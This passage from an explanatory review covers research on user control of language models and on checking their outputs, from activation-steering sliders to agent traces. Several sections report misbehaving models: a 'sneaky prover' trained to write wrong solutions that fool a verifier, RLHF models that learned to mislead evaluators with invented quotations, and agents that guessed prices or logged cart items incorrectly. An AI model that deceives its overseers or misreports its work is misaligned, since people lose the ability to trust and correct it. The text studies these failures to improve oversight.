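With only 12 participants, the study is more useful as a record of how people use the tool. They made 530 widgets, about half of them sliders, and 86% of their later adjustments were to sliders. They tended to set a dropdown once and leave it. Eight preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, while 11 preferred the widgets for writing in which style mattered. Five sometimes typed a new preference into the prompt because no widget covered it.

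### Steering through the model's activations

Malleable Prompting changes the probabilities at the end of the network's computation. Activation steering intervenes earlier. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect contrasting examples, such as suggestions for expensive and for cheap outings, and find the direction in these numbers that best separates the two groups. This direction is called a steering vector. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of the vector to the activations:

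h ← h + d · v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the steering vector and d is the strength. If the list were 2 and 5 and the vector were 1 and −1, a strength of 3 would change the list to 5 and 2. A positive strength might push the answers towards luxury and a negative one towards bargains. Too much strength in either direction makes the text degenerate.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026) built three interfaces for setting this strength and compared them with an ordinary chatbot. Fourteen people rated their own preferences, then used all four for everyday planning, such as choosing a gift or a restaurant. In SELECT, the user can adjust a slider from −100 to 100 at any point in the conversation. In CALIBRATE, the user compares pairs of answers before the chat begins, and the software moves the strength towards the preferred ones. LEARN has no visible control, and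 the software adjusts the strength when the user complains, for instance that the gifts are too expensive.

Bo and colleagues measured the preference expressed in each answer by comparing its wording with Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Interface | Steering strength and answers | Answers and the user's own preference |
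|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CALIBRATE | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| LEARN | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary chat | no steering | 0.11 |

SELECT provides better evidence for steering than CALIBRATE, although CALIBRATE appeared to do best. SELECT's slider affected the answers, and the answers matched people's preferences. CALIBRATE's steering strength had almost no relation to its answers, so steering can hardly explain why they suited people so well. Ordinary prompting may explain part of CALIBRATE's success. One participant who wanted luxury ended calibration at −75, far towards the budget end, and then typed requests for designer options to correct it.

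No steered chatbot differed significantly from the ordinary one in user satisfaction or perceived control. Every participant rated a steered version highest for future use, with six favoring SELECT, five LEARN and three CALIBRATE. Some wanted to control the setting themselves, while others were glad to leave it to the software. Bo and colleagues call their ordinary chatbot a relatively weak baseline because it didn't help users state their preferences. A chatbot that asked about the budget at the start might have done as well as the slider.

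### What does 40% luxury mean?

Even with SELECT, the slider's direction matched the participant's stated preference in only 86% of cases, although participants set it themselves. One of them said that a number depends on how the chatbot and the user each understand a preference. A participant in Zhang's study dealt with this by first pushing a slider to its maximum to find the limit. With CALIBRATE, people avoid this problem by comparing two answers instead of interpreting a number, like the participants in Vafa's experiment who steered an image generator by choosing among variations.

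Sliders are harder to predict when people combine several. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that a single personality trait became steadily stronger as the setting rose. The researchers had left out settings that badly degraded the text, so the result applies only to a safe middle range. Within that range, a single slider seems dependable. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a user study of personality sliders, one participant found it hard to imagine the combined effect of several settings. Seven asked for ready-made personalities, such as a business coach, that they could then adjust.

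*A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) describes a box with five physical sliders for traits such as vibrancy and neuroticism. Each slider has five positions, which makes 3,125 possible personalities. The sliders work by having GPT-4o rewrite the character's replies to fit the settings, not by changing the model's activations. Setting abstract traits one by one proved demanding, so the team added a table of descriptive adjectives and began a second version in which users choose from a few profiles.

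Feature steering raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the activation steering described so far, researchers decide in advance which quality to control. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, instead produces a large catalogue of directions, called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Linus Lee's parenthood edit strengthened one such feature. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* sought to make feature steering usable for people without technical training. It found that existing tools overwhelmed people with the number of features. In its user tests, the most valuable use was making a persona for a particular purpose, and its interface is designed around that use.

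These projects suggest that most people want a good starting point more than many independent controls. A preset is somewhat less precise, but the user can see what it does by reading one reply.

### When typing beats steering the activations

A sentence of instructions often works better than activation steering, even though activation steering sounds more precise. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark treated the autoencoders unfairly. With better-chosen and better-labelled features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. But this makes them competitive with retraining, not necessarily with written instructions, and choosing the features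 requires a supervised procedure.

How well steering vectors compare with prompting depends a good deal on what the user wants to change. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over personality, sentiment and language at three levels, from broad to specific. On one model, a common way of computing steering vectors scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific. A vector trained directly for the task fell less, from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed at around 3.0 at all three levels. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar split: steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1). A vector can apparently strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it cannot easily supply the many facts needed to imitate a particular person.

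Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that a prompt affects some tokens much more than others, whereas most steering methods push equally hard on all of them. Its method varies the strength from token to token and compares well with prompting on *AxBench* and on personas, although prompting stays ahead on complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026), prompting is still the strongest method on *AxBench*, but the new steering method beats it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models. The *AxBench* results differ between the two papers, so the ranking there probably depends on the method and the model.

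Most of these tests measure whether a quality or concept appears in the text. A slider is meant to control how much of it appears, which typed instructions do poorly, as the slope of 0.32 for typed numbers shows. This suggests that people should type the content and anything specific, and use sliders for a few broad qualities that they adjust often. Bo's participants did roughly this, and one described setting the slider for one dimension and tuning the rest through conversation.

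Prompting and steering can also affect the same answer. In Bo's tests without users, the researchers steered a model towards budget choices and then prompted it for luxury. Its camping suggestions became somewhat better but stayed affordable. Keeping them affordable is useful if the slider reflects the user's budget, but a nuisance if the user has forgotten an old setting.

### Seeing and changing what the chatbot assumes about you

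A chatbot's answers can depend on the user attributes a model infers, which the user normally can't see. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an early tool for displaying these inferences. The researchers generated thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict these attributes from the activations of Llama 2, an open model. A panel beside the chat shows the current predictions with a percentage for each. The user can pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to "male", and the software then steers the activations in that direction and rewrites the answer.

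Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the chatbot's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Wrong guesses could also be informative, because they affected the chatbot's answers. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

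The controls were a good way to find bias. When a participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people noticed that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. In the researchers' own tests, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

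In the flight example, the model may withhold options from any user it infers is poor, or the steering may be so blunt that it causes behaviour no real low-income user would encounter. Chen and colleagues show that pinning an attribute changes the answers, but they did not compare these changes with the answers that people of different incomes actually get. Either way, a user who pins "low" to get cheaper suggestions may also get false information about flights, and the interface does not warn of this.

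Participants liked the dashboard and wanted to see the model's guesses, rating that wish 6.1 out of 7, though the guesses made several of them uncomfortable. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, so other people may react differently.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used a related technique to show people what kind of chatbot their instructions would create. Eighty participants wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support and predicted its traits. About half then saw a chart of trait scores that the software had computed from the model's activations. Compared with these scores, people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest than the scores indicated, and less prone to sycophancy, which is flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

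The chart didn't help them do anything about it. Those who saw the chart wrote 1.64 versions of the prompt on average, against 1.58 for the others, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar traits. Those who saw the chart were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour, yet they rated its helpfulness at 6 out of 7. They also reported more trust in the chatbot at the end, 5.6 against 5.1, but their trust had not risen significantly more than the other group's.

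The scores were only a rough standard. In the researchers' checks, they tracked empathy and toxicity well, sycophancy only moderately, and the tendency to make things up quite poorly. A chart that people like and trust could encourage over-reliance if it is a poor guide to whether the chatbot will make things up. Karny and colleagues suggest letting users change the traits directly, which would make their chart more like TalkTuner. They also think ten minutes with an easy task may have been too little for the chart to make a difference. Their result is still a reason for caution about studies of this kind, including Zhang's, in which the largest differences are in how people felt about the interface.

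### Splitting the job into steps

Users can also gain control by dividing a task into steps and inspecting what passes between them. Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) tested this in *AI Chains*, before ChatGPT existed. One task was to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions. With a single prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete suggestions for all three problems in the feedback. In their chain, the model first listed the problems, then suggested improvements for each one, and finally combined everything into a paragraph. Users could change a step's prompt, rearrange the chain, or edit the text between steps, for example to delete a bad suggestion before it reached the final paragraph.

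Twenty people each did one task both with the chain and with a plain text box, using the same model. Of two judges who did not know which was which, one preferred the chained results 85% of the time and the other 80%. Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 without it.

People also behaved differently with the chain, which is stronger evidence than their ratings. With the text box, they repeated the previous run unchanged 51% of the time, hoping for a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. When they edited, they refined the model's text 77% of the time with the chain and 41% with the text box, where they more often discarded the output and started again. The chain took about two minutes longer on average, but the difference was not significant.

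The researchers had designed the chains in advance, and much of the improvement in quality may come from their skill at dividing the task. Fifteen participants suggested changes to the chain, and 11 got one to work, so the skill isn't confined to experts. Current models handle several requirements at once far better than the one in the study, and many plan steps of their own, so the gain in quality would probably be smaller today. Being able to correct an intermediate result is still useful, especially when an agent carries out the steps by itself.

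Four participants in the study set a high temperature for the brainstorming step, to get more varied ideas, and a low one for translation. Developers who use Anthropic's newest models can no longer set the temperature, so they would have to ask for varied ideas in the prompt.

### Menus of things to ask for

A slider for "sarcastic" doesn't help if the user has to think of sarcasm first. Shneiderman (2026) addresses this problem in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, which returns to the subject of direct manipulation. He argues that people recognise options more easily than they recall them, and that a blank prompt box relies entirely on recall. His proposed panel keeps the box and adds four lists of checkboxes below it, for goal, style, tone and format. A user could type a request for a coming-of-age story set in Seattle in 1960, then tick "fiction", "conversational"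 and "optimistic". He also hopes that a panel would remove the impression of a human-like agent and make clear that the user is responsible for the result.

The main assistants already have some of these options, but they are hard to find. According to Shneiderman, ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles in April 2026, and most users did not know about them. He says ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all rely on a blank box that gives little guidance.

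Shneiderman reports no user test of his panel. His examples of successful control panels are websites for booking flights, hotels and restaurants, where every customer enters much the same details, such as a date and the number of people. Requests to a language model vary far more, and a fixed list of tones would get in the way of someone debugging a spreadsheet. Shneiderman suggests that AI could adapt the panel to the context and set its defaults.

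Zhang's prototype provides some indirect evidence for this adaptive version. Its suggestion button adds up to three preferences to a short prompt, for example by turning a request for a phone comparison into one for a funny blog post with a table. All 12 participants valued the button, and one explained that revising is much easier than creating. Users applied it to 22 of their 24 first prompts and accepted 17 of the suggested versions unchanged. The suggestions may have been very good, but users may also have fixated on the first one. Someone who accepts "funny" because it was suggested may not have worked out what the post should be like.

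## What makes a model's answer easy to check?

Most readers of a blog post comparing two phones can tell whether it is funny, but not whether the battery figures in its table are right. The gulf of evaluation is often wide for facts, calculations and code, because a language model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Developers can narrow it by training the model to write answers that are easier to check, or by adding something to the answer, such as links to sources.

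### Checking an answer and explaining it

An answer is legible if a reader can spot its errors, while an explanation describes how the model reached the answer. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that an answer can be legible without an explanation, and can have an explanation without being legible. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it without knowing how the model found the factors. A full record of the arithmetic inside the network would explain the answer exactly, but nobody could use it to spot a mistake. The reasoning traces that many models show are closer to explanations, so they don't necessarily make an answer easier to check.

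### Completeness and soundness

Whether an answer is checkable depends on who is checking. Kirchner and colleagues call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that judges them the verifier, and they define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is built to fool it. In symbols:

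Completeness: correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1, for every problem x

Soundness: if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0, for every problem x and every prover π′ in H

Here π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x. The function "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v is the verifier's verdict, which is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. H is the prover's model family, so the verifier only has to be robust to provers from that family.

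Neither condition is enough alone, because a verifier can accept every right solution by accepting everything, and it can be sound by rejecting everything. No real model or person meets both conditions fully, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that is hard to fool with limited effort.

### Training against a weaker checker

The training method is a game between a large model from the GPT-4 family, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier, which was typically pretrained with about a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the prover. The problems are grade-school maths with known answers. The prover is instructed to play either the helpful prover, which should write correct solutions, or the sneaky prover, which should write wrong solutions that look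 right.

Each round starts by training the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, half right and half wrong, so that it learns to score the right ones higher. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Both models go back to their original weights before the next round. Only the verifier's training examples change, to include wrong solutions that fooled the previous verifier.

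The software sets the reward by generating several solutions to a problem in the same role and subtracting their average verifier score from each score. A solution with an above-average score gains the difference if it suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions that score 4, 1 and 1. The average is 2, so the first solution gets 2 if it is correct and −2 if it isn't. The other two get −1 even if they are correct, which pushes the helpful prover to be convincing as well as correct.

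The researchers also tried a simpler reward, which gave each solution that suited its role the verifier's score and every other solution a fixed penalty. This worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could sort solutions by style without looking for errors.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find over the rounds. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly makes Shawna 9 but then miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the multiplication is now correct, so the reader has to go back to the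 question to find the mistake.

Training with a verifier ten times smaller became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To find out whether solutions that were easy for the small verifier to check were also easy for people, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. For comparison, some solutions came from a prover trained only to get the right final answer. This prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily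 optimised ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where checking matters most.

People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and were correct much more often.

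The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. People seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky prover's work as training went on, but this comes from a pilot study with ten people and a one-minute limit. They saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The main test shows only that people got better at catching a helpful model's ordinary mistakes, while soundness would require that they could catch a model trained to fool them.

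### The legibility tax

Training a model for checkability raised its accuracy only half as much as training it for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% with training for checkability and 80% with training for correct answers alone.

The tax may arise because the model works out its answer in the same text that the reader uses to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model work out the answer and training a second to turn that working into a clear proof. Kim and Lee built a system like this. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites each solution in checkable form and is penalized if it changes the final answer. As before, a sneaky version tries to get wrong answers past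 a small verifier.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lowered the accuracy. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is unknown whether people find its versions easier to check. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be a main cause of the tax. Many current models reason before they answer, so the tax may be smaller for them.

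Translation also adds a risk when the solver is wrong, because the translator must still keep the wrong answer and argue for it, much as the sneaky translator does. The reader then depends entirely on being able to check the translation. The translation also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer, so it could be legible without being an explanation.

### When persuasion pays

Developers also train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the language model may learn to be persuasive instead of correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this using questions about long stories and programming problems.

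For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could read the story and the model's argument. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs from before and after RLHF that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
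|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The training partly rewarded this, because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model and instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human checking.

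Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to about 480 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left too little text to determine the answer to 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

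They then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern didn't return. The missing text explains much of the poor accuracy, but perhaps not the whole original result. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, since human raters often lack information too.

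Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments. They agree that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people. Wen's results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue well. But the results are weak evidence about how often normal training produces such a model, because Wen's model often couldn't have found the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. A similar problem could arise in ordinary use if developers train on thumbs-up ratings from people who couldn't check the answer.

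### Do citations help people catch mistakes?

Soundness applies to interfaces too. A link to a source helps readers catch mistakes only if wrong answers are less likely than right ones to come with a link that appears to support them. Links can do harm if people trust an answer merely because it has them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant search results or links taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

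People checked citations for just under 10% of answers (193 of 1,976), and only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked any. "Checking" meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference wasn't significant and comes from a small number of answers, but it suggests that random citations raise trust mainly among people who don't check them. People who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check, so checking may not have caused the lower ratings.

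A larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), also found that citations raise trust. It showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on topics such as vaccines and gun control. People trusted answers with references more and were more willing to share them, whether or not the references were valid. However, the "invalid" version usually had only one bad reference, so the result shows that people overlook a single broken or invented reference, but not that they would trust an answer in which every reference was bad.

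Both experiments measured trust, but more trust is good if the answer is right. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and count how often people accept them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did this, first in a small study where 16 people answered factual and reasoning questions with ChatGPT. When they used it as they normally would, its first answer was wrong 13 times, and they accepted nine of those answers. They rejected only one of 34 right answers.

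Checking sources helped some people catch ChatGPT's mistakes. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square after that held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and got the question right. Across the study, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. Another four times, people checked sources but still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

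The researchers followed this with a larger, preregistered experiment using yes-or-no questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links. Participants relied less on the wrong answers when the answers included links. This doesn't contradict the finding that links raise trust. The participants had a definite question to get right, and they could follow the links but couldn't otherwise search the web. Someone reading an AI summary about inflation has less reason to open a link and may take its presence as reassurance.

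An interface could therefore show the relevant source passage beside each claim, instead of printing only a row of numbers. Readers could then compare the claim with the passage without leaving the page. This would make checking easier, though a misleading quotation could still fool them, as Wen's experiment shows.

### Showing where the model is unsure

An interface can point to the parts of an answer that most need checking. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting statements in green when a search had found similar content, and in orange when it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust, and lowered it more when an answer had only orange highlights than when it had both colours.

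Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because nobody saw an answer with only green marks. The fall in trust may also have been justified, since the researchers used orange for claims with conflicting evidence online. More worryingly, people spent less time on highlighted answers. The marks should have directed them to the doubtful statements, but they may have just discounted the whole answer and moved on.

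The probabilities that a model computes for each token reflect its confidence in the wording as well as in the facts. If a model is sure that someone plays football but could write either "footballer" or "football player", each wording gets only part of the probability. This example comes from a participant in an early five-person study reported in *RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). Every participant who looked at the token probabilities said that they weren't enough to judge a statement by.

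### Comparing several answers

Another way to detect uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times. If it answers first that Rodrigo plays for Manchester City, then that he plays for Atlético Madrid, and then that he is a Costa Rican actor, it is probably guessing. Participants in Cheng's early study found it hard to compare answers by hand. One said they couldn't compare more than three, and another complained of having to go back and forth and memorise everything.

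RELIC does the comparison for the user. It splits an answer into individual claims, and a second model checks whether each of the other answers supports or contradicts each claim. If the user selects "Rodrigo is a footballer", the software turns it into the question "What is Rodrigo's profession?" and finds the profession given in each of the other answers. The user can read the sentences for and against the claim, correct the text, and see whether the corrected version agrees better with the other answers.

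Cheng and colleagues had ten people use this tool to check text from InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. The participants often looked through the other answers for evidence and edited the text to test alternatives, and the researchers conclude that the tool helped them judge the text's reliability. Ten people are too few to estimate how many errors such a display would prevent. The tool also leaves users to decide how much disagreement is acceptable. In the early study, one person rejected any claim that appeared in only a few of the answers, while two others accepted a claim if more answers supported it than contradicted it.

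Conflicting answers can prompt people to check further even without a special tool. In the ChatGPT study, one participant saw the date of Tesla's first car change from 2008 to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Some participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, but a model that is wrong about the size of a Go board may give the same wrong answer every time. A display like RELIC's would then show no conflict, and the user would need an outside source to find the mistake.

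## Does seeing an agent's reasoning and actions help people find its errors?

Some answers give the user almost nothing to check. If an agent reports how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the figure alone doesn't show which ticket prices the agent used or whether it guessed one of them. Most agents therefore also show a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions. In principle, the user can find the page in the trace where the agent read a price and see what went wrong.

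### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, is a typical example. Its agent can use a web browser, run code and handle files. The trace contains the plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots taken at regular intervals and, at the end, the answer. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

Records of an agent's reasoning and actions can be long. In the 100 real coding sessions used in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), they averaged about 54,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Reading all of that may take longer than doing the task by hand. A summary saves time but may leave out the line that contains the mistake.

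### Errors that people missed in the full log

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI's trace. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in:

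- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a cooking site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

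Participants found the text and screenshots repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. The study shows that people miss many errors even with a complete record, at least when they are handling several tasks at once. It had no group without a trace, so it can't show how many errors the trace helped people catch.

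### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter versions of the trace by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short written justification whose underlined phrases opened annotated screenshots. The specification design had a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, such as searching for trains on the right day, and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

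Participants imagined coming back to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Design | Correct judgements, wrong answers only | Correct judgements, all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each design had its own three tasks, so the specification's may have been easier to judge. People using it also took about two minutes longer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of its advantage may come from that extra reading.

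Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the same. This mistake is easy to make because a sensible plan can include a badly executed step. For the aquarium question, the plan would be to find the prices, add up four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. That plan is sound, and it looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or made it up. A flowchart mostly shows the plan, which the agent usually gets right.

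Seeing the process still helped some people. One participant correctly rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked, as the task required, whether the people who wrote the reviews had children. Others felt lost when the checklist didn't show the evidence in the order events happened. One explained that after spotting an early error they would distrust everything that followed, which is hard to do if the display reorders the steps.

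### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested an interface that combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant line and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

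Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When people correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −41/62, or about −0.66, and the published value after correction is −0.65.

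Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. But when they failed to notice that an answer was wrong, they were more confident in it with the new interface than with the old one (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale, g = 0.85).

These estimates are all rough because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may have saved no time. When every answer is counted, it saved only 12 seconds. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The interval for accuracy reaches 0.94, so a useful gain is possible.

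The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the trace listed it as met, even when it wasn't. These ticks add no evidence, but they look like the result of a check. Ticks based on an independent check might work better. Participants could also use their own browsers, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

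### Reading the reasoning behind an answer

Chatbots often show reasoning without any actions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning helps people who can follow an argument but can't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Each group had 25 people.

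| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which raised their overall accuracy from 54% to 60%. This result is slightly more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But the trace didn't help people catch mistakes, which is its main purpose in oversight. When people saw arguments for and against an answer, they accepted about seven fewer wrong answers in a hundred, a modest gain that a larger experiment would need to confirm.

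Participants were also poor judges of what explained the model's thinking. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They found the real traces helpful in 56.5% of cases, the lowest rate of all.

Explanations did better with logic questions from the US law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who saw a model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, the best result among four kinds of support but still less than half. A logic question includes all the facts needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation, which isn't possible with an unfamiliar physics formula.

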